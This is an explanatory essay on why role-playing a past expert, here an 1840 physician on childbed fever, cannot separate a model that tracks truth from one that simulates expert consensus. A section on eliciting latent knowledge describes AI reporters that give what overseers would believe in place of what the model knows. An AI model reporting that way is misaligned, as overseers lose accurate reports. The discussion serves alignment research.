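# Why asking a modern language model to answer as a past expert cannot separate truth from consensus

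## What is the past-expert test, and what would it have to show?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them about medicine, law, history and many other subjects. Because the models learned from text that people wrote, their answers might follow the facts or what people believe the facts to be. The difference usually doesn't matter, because people have the facts right on most settled questions, but it matters a great deal where the experts are wrong.

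The past-expert test is a simple attempt to find out whether a language model separates truth from consensus. A user tells the model to answer as an expert of some earlier date, such as a physician in 1840, and asks about something that experts then got wrong. The model gives an answer typical of the period. The user then drops the role, repeats the question and gets the modern answer. The two answers may suggest that the model keeps what is true apart from what people believed, but whether they show this depends on how the model arrives at each one.

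### What training stores and what a prompt changes

Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", the penalty at "France" is about 1.6 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 if it gave 0.9. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text.

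The target in that procedure is always the word that somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. The speaker in *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk about models trained only on old texts, describes this stage as training a model "to imitate text, not to say true things". Much of what people write is accurate, so the model still picks up many true claims, and *Truthful AI* (2021) calls the resulting systems "somewhat" truthful by default. Its examples of failure come from GPT-3, a 2020 model, which repeated the popular misconception when asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses. *Truthful AI* separates such errors from mistakes in arithmetic. A wrong sum is a failure to predict the text well, and a larger model will probably get the sum right. But a model that repeats a myth in a context where people commonly repeat it has predicted the text correctly.

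Developers now add further stages of training, in which human raters or automatic checks score whole answers and the model's weights are adjusted to favour answers that score well. This pushes models towards correct answers more directly, though human raters can only reward what they believe is correct. Automatic checks can do better in some fields. In a board game, for example, a program can use the rules to determine who won, regardless of anyone's opinion. A modern model may therefore have learned to follow the truth in some areas and opinion in others.

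After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The context, which is the text the model receives as input, including the user's instructions, can change. A persona prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a named person or kind of person, changes only the context. Telling a model that it is a physician in 1840 makes "miasma" more likely to appear in its answer and "streptococcus" less likely, but the weights still hold whatever the model learned from twentieth-century textbooks.

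### Truth-trackers and belief-simulators

A truth-tracker, as the term is used here, is a model whose own answers, meaning those it gives when nobody has assigned it a role, follow what is true, even where most people or experts are wrong. A belief-simulator is a model whose own answers follow what some group of people believes, whether or not it is true. Either can be imperfect. A truth-tracker can be ignorant or make mistakes, just as a badly made thermometer can still respond to temperature. Describing a model as a belief-simulator also requires naming the group, because a model that simulates the average internet user will repeat the myth about the brain, while one that simulates present-day neuroscientists will not.

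Philosophers have a related dispute about whether language models have beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) asks whether a model's internal states represent the world that produced its training text, or whether the model just predicts text reliably. On this account, even a state that represents the world need not be a belief, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining. This is close to the distinction between a truth-tracker and a simulator, but those labels describe whether a model's answers follow truth or consensus, and we can apply them without settling what goes on inside the model. Tests of coherence will not separate the two, because a truth-tracker and a good simulator of any group with coherent opinions should both do well on them. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measures, among other things, whether a model gives the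 same answer when someone rephrases the question, and whether changing one answer correctly changes others that follow from it.

Ordinary training text does little to distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that simulates expert consensus, because the true answer and the accepted answer are the same on most settled questions. Suppose that the consensus, meaning what most relevant experts now hold, is wrong on 20 of 1,000 factual questions. A perfect truth-tracker would get all 1,000 right, and a perfect simulator of the experts would get 980. But the examiner would naturally take the answer key from the experts, and marked against that key, the simulator would score 1,000 and the truth-tracker 980. The two models would differ only on the 20 questions where the examiner is mistaken without knowing it.

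Overturned scientific beliefs seem to offer a way to separate truth from consensus. An examiner can learn what the experts of a given date believed (the period belief) from the books they left, and can take the right answer, or at least a much better one, from what scientists found out afterwards. The examiner can then say exactly where the two differ.

### Childbed fever in 1840

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, is a good case because the old error about its cause led to many deaths and physicians left detailed records of their reasoning. It struck women within three days of giving birth and often killed them within the week. Doctors now attribute it to a bacterial infection of the upper genital tract, most often with a streptococcus, an explanation nobody could have given in 1840.

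*The Attempt to Understand Puerperal Fever* (Hallett, 2005) surveys treatises published in Britain between 1760 and 1850 and finds two main camps. One held that the fever was an inflammation, a disorder of the blood and circulation that might start with injuries during labour, and bled patients copiously and early. The other blamed putrid matter that the body had failed to expel or had absorbed from foul air or another patient, and thought bleeding weakened women who were already declining. Inflammation had the larger following by the early nineteenth century, but the two camps never resolved the dispute. Hallett calls this a "pre-paradigm era", Thomas Kuhn's term for the time before a science has agreed on a shared framework.

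Robert Ferguson, a professor at King's College, London, and senior physician to the General Lying-in Hospital, probably gave the nearest thing to an authoritative answer for 1840. He argued in 1839 that childbed fever took four forms, all caused by a "vitiation of the fluids". He compared the womb after childbirth to the stump of an amputated limb and held that noxious matter passed from this wound into the blood. In support, he cited experiments in which French investigators had put pus into the circulation of dogs and produced similar symptoms. The reviewer who described this argument in April 1839, in a notice of Ferguson's *Essays on the Most Important Diseases of Women*, thought the general tenor of the doctrine "at once comprehensive and exact". Physicians elsewhere were coming to a similar view. In 1846 an English reviewer of Litzmann's *The Nature, History, and Treatment of Childbed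 Fever* wrote that most eminent recent observers considered it a disease of the blood.

This is only partly wrong. Ferguson did not know about living germs, but his account of a poison that enters through a wound in the womb and spreads in the blood describes sepsis fairly well. Anyone who wants to mark a model's answer as "the false belief of 1840" has to decide which part of it was false.

Whether doctors and midwives carried the disease from one patient to another was a separate question, and the correct answer had been in print for 45 years. In 1795 Alexander Gordon, a physician in Aberdeen, published a treatise on an epidemic in that city, with a table of 77 cases. He found that the disease struck only women whose practitioner or nurse had previously attended a patient with it, and he admitted carrying it to a great many women himself. Gordon wrote that when he heard which midwife or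 nurse would attend a birth, he "could venture to foretell what women would be affected with the disease". The Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes quoted the treatise at length in *The Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever* (1843).

According to Hallett, Gordon was also perhaps the most insistent of the inflammation theorists. Gordon saw no contradiction in this, and compared the disease to the festering of a surgeon's finger scratched while dissecting a putrid body. But readers could accept one part of his treatise and ignore the other. In 1842 a Philadelphia publisher reprinted it in *The History, Pathology, and Treatment of Puerperal Fever, and Crural Phlebitis*, a collection edited by Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics. A local journal's notice of the collection praised Gordon's vigorous bleeding of patients and did not mention contagion.

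Journals were publishing evidence of transmission in 1840. In January the *London Medical Gazette* printed a letter from a Mr. Roberton of Manchester, which Holmes summarises, about a midwife who had delivered thirty women in one month. Sixteen of them caught the fever and died. The 25 other midwives at her charity, who together delivered about 380 women a month, had no cases. In May *The Lancet* reported a London meeting at which one speaker described a practitioner in Woolwich who had lost sixteen patients in a year while neighbouring surgeons lost none. But a standard American textbook by Dewees denied that the disease in that country had ever given "the slightest ground for the belief that it is contagious", and several leading French writers also opposed the idea of contagion.

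It is hard to say how many physicians were on each side. Holmes claimed that very few authorities disbelieved in contagion, but he was arguing for contagion himself. Hallett judges that contagion through birth attendants was a rather marginal topic in the writings of the time, which dealt far more with how the fever arose within the body. Both could be right if many British doctors accepted that attendants sometimes carried the disease but did not regard this as the main thing to explain. The disagreement clearly continued for decades after 1840. Beecrofft, in *Illustrations of the Contagious Nature of Puerperal Fever* (1848), believed that most English colleagues now accepted contagion and that the French school still denied it. In 1864 Miller, in *Observations on Puerperal Fever*, told the Illinois State Medical Society that medical men still held and taught "the most opposite opinions"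 on the point.

The two best-known figures, Holmes and Ignaz Semmelweis, came after the date of the test. Holmes's essay of 1843 gathered dozens of cases like Roberton's and advised any physician with two cases close together to give up midwifery for at least a month. It had few readers at first because the journal that carried it folded within a year, according to an 1855 review of the reprint, *Puerperal Fever, as a Private Pestilence*. Semmelweis reached a related conclusion in 1847 at the General Hospital in Vienna, after his colleague Jacob Kolletschka, a pathologist, died of a finger wound from an autopsy. The findings in Kolletschka's body resembled those in the dead mothers. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* describes how Semmelweis inferred that "cadaveric matters" caused the fever and, from June, had doctors and students wash their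 hands in chlorine before entering the clinic. The washing markedly reduced the deaths, as *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* reports. Most obstetricians on the Continent still rejected the doctrine and, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*, went on blaming a miasma of cosmic or earthly origin. Louis Pasteur grew the streptococcus from a patient's blood about thirty years later.

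Physicians in 1840 disagreed about what causes childbed fever. If a model answering as one of them blames vitiated fluids, it is stating a period belief. If it replies that doctors carry the fever from patient to patient, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it is stating a period belief, such as Gordon's or Roberton's, or drawing on its knowledge of Semmelweis and Pasteur.

### What would count as evidence

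Suppose that someone runs the test and gets a result R. Write T for the hypothesis that the model is a truth-tracker and B for the hypothesis that it is a belief-simulator. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the result on the odds between them:

P(T | R) / P(B | R) = [P(R | T) / P(R | B)] × [P(T) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds before the test. The test changes these odds only through the fraction in square brackets, the likelihood ratio. If a truth-tracker would produce R nine times in ten and a belief-simulator three times in ten, the ratio is 3 and the odds in favour of T triple. If each would produce R nineteen times in twenty, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Even a fluent and historically exact speech on the vitiation of the fluids is evidence about T and B only to the extent that one kind of model is more likely than the other to produce it.

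Before asking the question about childbed fever, a tester has to work out how each kind of model would answer. Both kinds would give the same answer to the persona prompt.

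## Why do a truth-tracker and a belief-simulator pass the test equally well?

Take a yes-or-no claim, q, such as "doctors and midwives carry childbed fever from one patient to another". It may be true or false, physicians in 1840 may or may not have believed it, and experts may or may not believe it today. If a model gives one answer about q in the role of the physician and another in its own voice, the difference doesn't show that it separates truth from consensus, for these reasons:

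1. A user who tells a model to answer as a physician in 1840 is in effect asking what such a physician would have said about q.
2. That is a question about history, and its true answer is the period belief. A truth-tracker that knows the history and follows the instruction will voice the period belief, even where that belief is false.
3. A belief-simulator told to simulate the physicians of 1840 will voice it too.
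4. Once the user drops the role, the truth-tracker gives the truth about q, and a simulator of present-day experts gives their consensus. The tester chose q because experts have changed their minds about it, and took the right answer from those same experts. So the two models agree again.

How readily a model plays a part depends largely on how its developers trained it, and has no obvious connection with whether its own answers follow truth or consensus. Playing a part is arguably different from answering a question about history, and a strict truth-tracker might refuse to say anything false even in a role. But a simulator of present-day doctors might refuse too, since those doctors would also object to recommending heavy bloodletting.

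A model that passes the test must keep the beliefs of 1840 apart from those of today, because a model with only one set of opinions could not give both answers. But a student who has memorised one medical textbook from 1840 and another from 2026 could also give both answers, and those answers would not show whether the student had ever checked the newer book against a patient.

### Selection by hindsight

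A truth-tracker and a simulator of today's experts pass equally well largely because of how the tester picks the claims. The tester can check whether the experts of 1840 and today's experts agree about a claim, but can consult only today's experts about which group is right. A list of overturned beliefs is therefore a list of claims on which the two groups disagree. Today's experts are presumably right about most of these claims, and on those the two models give the same answer. If the physicians of 1840 were right about one after all, the models would differ, but the tester would mark the truth-tracker wrong for agreeing with them. The models would also differ on errors that experts have held continuously since 1840, but nobody would think to put those on the list.

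An examiner in Paris in 1858 could easily have made this mistake by listing, among medicine's discarded errors, Semmelweis's idea that doctors' hands carry childbed fever. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* recounts that in that year Dubois, a leading French medical authority, said the idea had turned out to be wrong and that perhaps even Vienna had forgotten it. In Berlin, the pathologist Virchow still blamed the weather for the disease. On that item, the examiner would have given a mark to a simulator of the French medical establishment and taken one from a truth-tracker.

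Hindsight also affects which past experts seem to have been ahead of their time. Today Alexander Gordon is remembered for recognizing in 1795 that attendants spread childbed fever. In 1842 Charles Meigs praised him for bleeding patients, calling him "the reformer of the therapia of puerperal fever", according to the notice of *The History, Pathology, and Treatment of Puerperal Fever, and Crural Phlebitis*. Meigs described taking 52 ounces of blood in one day from a woman of about twenty, and thought she would have died without it. *The little-known history of cleanliness and the forgotten pioneers of handwashing* (Poczai and Karvalics, 2022) reports that Meigs later dismissed Holmes's work on contagion as "childish and sassy dreaming". A tester in Philadelphia in 1842 who wanted an example of neglected insight could have chosen Gordon's treatise, as a tester might now, but because of its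 advice on bleeding.

Only claims on which today's consensus is wrong would separate the two kinds of model. Some surely exist, given how often experts have been wrong before, but nobody can yet list them with the correct answers. Waiting for experts to correct themselves doesn't help by itself, because by then developers will be training new models on texts that contain the correction, and the claim will have joined the list of overturned beliefs. To tell the models apart, a test has to record the model's answer before the correction or check it against something other than expert opinion.

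### What the answers do to the odds

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a tester starts with no preference between the hypotheses, so that T (truth-tracker) and B (belief-simulator) each have a probability of 0.5. The result R is that the model voices the period belief in role and the modern view out of role. Both kinds of model do this reliably, so let each produce R with a probability of 0.95. Then

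P(T | R) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

and the tester has learned nothing about which kind of model it is.

Now take a claim on which today's consensus is wrong, and suppose that the tester somehow knows this. Let R be the true answer, given in the model's own voice. A truth-tracker may lack the evidence to get it right, so give it a probability of 0.70. A simulator of the experts would give the true answer only by accident, say with a probability of 0.05. Then

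P(T | R) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93

A single answer of this kind would be stronger evidence about T than any number of answers about vitiated fluids. If the model gave the consensus answer instead, the probability of T would fall to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95), or 0.24.

The tester doesn't know which claims these are, though, which removes most of the benefit. Suppose the consensus is wrong on 2% of claims, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, and both kinds of model mistakenly dissent on 5% of the claims it gets right. A simulator then dissents on 5% of all claims. A truth-tracker dissents on 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.3%. When a model contradicts the experts on a claim picked at random, the probability that it is a truth-tracker rises from 0.50 to only about 0.56, because most of a truth-tracker's dissents would be mistakes.

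### Four replies about childbed fever

Suppose a tester tells a model to answer as a physician in 1840 and asks what causes childbed fever and how it spreads. The table lists four possible replies and how each hypothesis would explain them.

| Reply in the role | If the model is a truth-tracker | If the model is a belief-simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority view:** the fever arises within the body, from inflammation or corrupted fluids | It correctly reports what most such physicians held | It simulates the group that the user named |
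| **Modern view:** bacteria infect the womb, and unwashed hands can carry them there | It slips out of the role and gives the truth | It slips out of the role and gives the belief of today's experts |
| **Hedge:** the fever can arise by itself, but attendants may sometimes carry it | It correctly reports a divided profession, or mixes the role with what it knows | It simulates a divided profession, or mixes the beliefs of 1840 with those of today |
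| **Minority view:** attendants are the main reason the fever spreads | It picks the period opinion that it knows to be nearest the truth | It picks the period opinion that modern authors quote most often |

The majority view depended on where the physician practised. The authorities in Vienna blamed atmospheric, cosmic and miasmatic influences. The British treatises that Hallett surveyed favoured inflammation, and Holmes complained that two of the textbooks American doctors relied on either denied contagion or never mentioned it. Modern summaries tend to leave out these differences. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, a recent review, gives the prevailing theories of infection as bad air and an imbalance of the humours. A model that replies "miasma" may be repeating what present-day authors write about 1840 rather than what a British physician of the time would have put first.

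A reply that mentions streptococci obviously draws on later knowledge. Advice to wash one's hands need not, even if it comes seven years before Semmelweis. Poczai and Karvalics found that János Zsoldos, a Hungarian surgeon, told physicians and midwives in 1814 to wash with lime and soapy water before and after a birth. His book went through four editions. A typical physician in London or Boston probably didn't know of it, but the prompt didn't specify a typical physician or a city.

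The hedge is almost exactly the position of James Blundell, whose lectures on midwifery Holmes quotes, though it may look like a chatbot's usual caution. Blundell admitted that the fever might arise spontaneously and wrote that "its infectious nature may be plausibly disputed, I do not deny". He added that he would rather have the women of his own family give birth unaided in a stable than in the finest room where they would be exposed to the disease. A model could produce a similar reply by recalling Blundell, averaging the views of physicians of the time, or softening the modern answer until it sounded old.

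The minority view is the reply most likely to impress a tester, because it is both historically possible and close to the truth. A model could reach it in at least three ways. The first is leakage, in which the model uses information from after 1840 to choose among the opinions of the period. The second is recall, for which there was plenty of material. John Burton may have suggested in 1751 that the disease was infectious, and by 1801 Thomas Denman regarded Gordon's theory as "fully proved". The third is insight, in which the model infers contagion from evidence available at the time. Roberton's letter of January 1840, about the midwife whose patients caught the fever while her colleagues' patients did not, would have been enough to start from.

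Only insight would count in favour of T, and we can't tell from the reply whether it came from insight, leakage or recall. Experimenters can measure how often leakage affects a model's answers in general, but they can't use that rate to determine where one good answer came from. When a model's weights already encode the findings of Semmelweis and Pasteur, leakage and recall are simpler explanations than insight because neither requires the model to work anything out.

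A model's answer can be hard to mark even when we know the modern answer. In 1850 Semmelweis himself rejected the idea of direct contagion, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. He thought the fever was caused by decomposing organic matter, which could come from a patient with a different disease. In October 1847 the staff had examined a woman with cancer of the womb and then washed with only soap and water. Eleven of the twelve women who gave birth around the same time died. So a model that outputs "the fever is not contagious" may be repeating either Dewees, who was wrong, or Semmelweis, who was nearly right.

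### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem in training a model to report what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Sometimes the camera will show a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, and a good predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the picture. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about scenes that people can't judge.

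Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's account of what is happening into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the same video and reports that. People judge the training scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and receive the same penalty. If the labellers do make a mistake, the human simulator receives a lower penalty because it copies the mistake. When a thief fools the people watching, the two reporters give different answers, but nobody has a correct label to train on.

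In the past-expert test, today's experts are the labellers, and a claim on which they are wrong corresponds to the theft that nobody noticed. Better labellers only partly solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who staged the tampering write the labels, and then giving people AI assistants to help them understand more of what they see. In each case they describe a reporter that still passes by reasoning as well as anyone could with the improved human understanding, but fails on whatever is beyond that understanding. Similarly, if a tester replaces lay raters with professors of obstetrics, a simulator of the professors makes fewer errors than a simulator of the public, but it still makes the professors' errors.

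The Alignment Research Center, which produced the 2021 report, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and give a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One approach considers two worlds that look the same on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A direct translator gives different answers about the two worlds and a human simulator doesn't, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible, not likely. Their results therefore don't show how often real training produces a human simulator.

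Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the argument mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for chance events, an agent's decisions and the agent's score. In their simplest example, an AI reads a weather report with measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the score. The score can depend on the sunshine only through an evaluator's best guess, and the AI gets 1 point if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

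Under their central definition, a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every condition that occurs in training. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer that the evaluator would accept" are two such goals whenever the evaluator is always right in training. The past-expert test fits this definition closely, because "follow the truth" and "follow today's consensus" require the same behaviour on a list of overturned beliefs marked by today's experts.

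Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about an AI that learns to score as well as possible. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn their pattern, the AI will always become what they call an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest AI or an evaluation simulator. Their example is an AI trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict either bugs or what the engineer would call a bug, and the two differ only on code subtle enough to fool the engineer.

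The proofs assume an AI that behaves optimally under every change in its environment, which no actual language model does. The second theorem also applies only where the training method does not inherently favor either the honest AI or the simulator. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but not methods that tend to produce honest models or that examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Researchers can train truth probes, simple classifiers that read this internal activity, but *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that the probes may respond to how likely a statement sounds.

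The comparison is limited because the human simulator in the vault is dishonest: the predictor has registered the theft, but the reporter's answer contradicts this. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, and a truthful answer as a correct one. A language model that has absorbed its experts' error and repeats it is honest in their sense but still a belief-simulator, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't settle whether a model tracks truth or consensus.

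### Does training favour the truth?

Training may lead a model to favour truth before it takes the test, but an experiment on small models found this preference when errors were random and not when they were consistent. If the test can't change the odds between a truth-tracker and a belief-simulator, a defender might argue that the odds favoured truth from the start, because true claims fit together and errors are scattered. A model that has to predict a great deal of text might therefore find the truth easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of this idea by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would divide its probability equally between correct and wrong solutions. When the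 errors were random, the model with 86 million weights assigned 59% of its probability to the correct solutions. When the errors all followed one false rule, it assigned them 48.8%.

False medical doctrines are closer to the consistent rule. Inflammation theory explained the pain and the fever and recommended a treatment, and generations of physicians applied it in much the same way. Mathematics exercises differ greatly from medical texts, and the correct answer did prevail over one of Krestnikov's consistent rules, which corrupted only a single multiplication. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect training to filter out a well-organised error that most of the texts share.

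### One model, many questions

A model may not be wholly a truth-tracker or wholly a belief-simulator. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus from different stages of training. In one experiment, they showed each copy some obviously true and obviously false claims with the right labels, then asked about common misconceptions and about true claims that sound false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Over the course of training, the models switched repeatedly between following what is true and following what merely sounds true, rather than improving steadily. A copy that did well on one set of questions often did badly on another set of the same type.

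This is good evidence that T and B are too coarse to describe a whole model. It is weaker evidence about the difference between truth and expert consensus, because astronomers agree about the length of Mercury's day, and a perfect simulator of astronomers would get that question right. The experiment therefore separates expert knowledge from popular impression.

The past-expert test also fails for a model that follows the truth on some topics and today's experts on the rest. Let f be the share of topics on which the model follows the truth. On an overturned belief, the expected pair of answers has probability 0.95 whether f is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the result gives no information about f.

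If the likelihood ratio for each answer is exactly 1, asking more questions provides no evidence, because two hundred such ratios still multiply to 1. If the ratio differs even slightly from 1, many answers together can provide evidence. Suppose that a truth-tracker gives the expected answer with a probability of 0.95 and a belief-simulator with a probability of 0.94, perhaps because the truth-tracker is slightly more careful about history. If a model gives the expected answer to all 200 questions, the odds in favour of T rise by a factor of (0.95 / 0.94)^200, or about 8.

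But the tester would need a reason to think that truth-trackers are better at this, and simulating a group's beliefs is exactly what a belief-simulator does. If the two probabilities are swapped, the same 200 answers favour B by a factor of 8. The multiplication also assumes that the answers are independent, given the kind of model. If the model learned about childbed fever, bloodletting and miasma from the same few histories of medicine, a mistake in one of them could affect dozens of answers, and the 200 questions might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

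## How faithfully does a model reproduce what people believed in the past?

So far we have assumed that a model playing a past expert gives that expert's views. If it doesn't, we can't even use the past-expert test to learn what people used to believe. Researchers have compared this kind of role-play with real texts from the past and found that recent models imitate a period far better than 2024 models did but still tend to overdo the imitation.

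### What a simulated physician is made of

A model's training texts on medicine in 1840 include treatises, lectures and letters to journals by physicians of the time, as well as histories, textbooks and novels by later authors. A persona prompt can draw on both, but wording such as "a physician in 1840" probably favours the later authors, because people who use that phrase are usually writing about the past. Robert Ferguson, for example, had no reason to describe himself that way in his essays.

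*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes the same problem for present-day social groups. People seldom state their identity when they write about something else, so much of the text that names a group comes from outsiders. The researchers asked four models from 2023 to answer as members of 16 groups, then compared the answers with those of real members and of outsiders imitating them. In the role of a person with impaired vision, one model's answer included the phrase "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". When the question was about life as a member of the group, the answers for that persona were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks,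 such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The study did not test past experts, but the mechanism should be at least as strong for them, because everything written about the physicians of 1840 since they died comes from outsiders. Those outsiders also write more about errors that now look strange and people who turned out to be right, so Semmelweis gets many more pages than Litzmann. As a result, a model might portray the physicians of 1840 as opponents of handwashing, although the famous dispute about it began only in 1847.

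The written record of a period is also partial and unevenly preserved, so Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* against treating a model's output as what a population believed. These gaps matter less for physicians, who published a great deal, than for the midwives in Gordon's table. But users may well ignore the warning. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 121 people talked with talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1930, and tried to predict its moral judgments. Their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among people who did the same with a modern model, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

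Models also tend to understate disagreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the −log p penalty used in training, which they say rewards the most likely answer at the expense of minorities within a group. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because if 70% of physicians blamed childbed fever on inflammation and 30% blamed it on putrid matter, a model would minimize its average penalty by giving those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The later stages of training probably contribute more. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) argues that training on human ratings sharply reduces the variety of a model's answers, which makes it more useful as an assistant but less accurate at simulating a population. A tester who asked such a model about the cause of childbed fever a hundred times might get inflammation nearly every time and wrongly conclude that physicians had agreed.

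### Continuing a book from 1913

One possible remedy is to give the model real prose from the period. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. People are poor at dating short passages, so they trained a smaller model to estimate a date for each continuation.

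The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century. The researchers compared them with the estimates for the real books using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The divergence for GPT-4o was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. For GPT-1914, a small vintage model (one trained only on texts from before a chosen date), it was 0.006, although the model's continuations were less coherent.

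Fine-tuning, which changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples, worked much better. After GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, was fine-tuned on about two thousand examples from the same decade, the divergence was only 0.002. But the judging model had learned only to estimate dates, and it probably relied on coarse features of style.

The researchers therefore turned to human readers and to subjects that people now understand differently. One of their 250 passages was about beri-beri, a disease that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to poor nutrition. Another described sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. Three experts judged whether each model's answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini,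 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. The experts found the answers hard to judge, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be for 1914.

In a second test, new experts saw three model answers beside the real passage and tried to pick out the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, nearly twice as often as the fine-tuned model's answer (30%). They chose GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Some prompted answers were obviously not from the period because they included disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer in 1914 would have had reason to add. These disclaimers appeared in up to 20% of outputs, depending on the model.

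*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) also found that fine-tuned models kept the periods less separate than models trained from scratch on period texts did.

### The Chronologic benchmark

Newer models do much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, newspapers, trial records, textbooks and novels. In 359 questions, the model fills a gap in a passage. Another 273 ask for something new, such as a line of dialogue or an answer that might have appeared in a particular magazine. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, and in 62 of these the model should say that the period's knowledge doesn't supply an answer. The researchers avoided famous authors whose books a model might have memorised. To check for memorisation, they asked four models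 to fill in obscure names from 16 of the books, and the models got none right in 240 attempts.

Each question comes with a description of its context, because people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now, and the label "Victorian" describes none of them very well. For example, one question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Its context is a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, who wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves before Macaulay intervened. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British government report that credits Macaulay. That answer is also an authentic opinion from the past, but it isn't Basu's.

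The benchmark has two scoring routes. On the first, the researchers measure how much probability a model gives to the authentic answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. On the second, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the questions, another model then decides whether this answer is at least as good as the authentic one. For the other 346, a judging model compares it in pairs with several authentic and flawed answers. A statistical method similar to chess ratings turns the wins and losses into a strength, θ, for each answer, where

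P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(θb − θa))

The researchers convert the strengths into scores on a scale where authentic answers average about 90 out of 100.

One of these questions asks, from the viewpoint of an American army engineer in 1861, whether rifled guns will replace the large smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. GPT-4o wrote that the two would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer had a strength of −1.65, while two real passages had strengths of 1.40 and 4.33. By the formula, even the weaker real passage would beat GPT-4o's answer about 95% of the time. The answer scored only 16, probably because the judging instructions penalise too much confidence that rifled guns will win, which an engineer in 1861 couldn't have known.

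Underwood and colleagues score style separately. A classifier estimates the date of each answer, and a model gets a date fidelity of 100 if these estimates make its answers as hard to tell from period prose as real passages are. The table gives results for free writing.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing new passages | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
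| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period texts | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, with swapped contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
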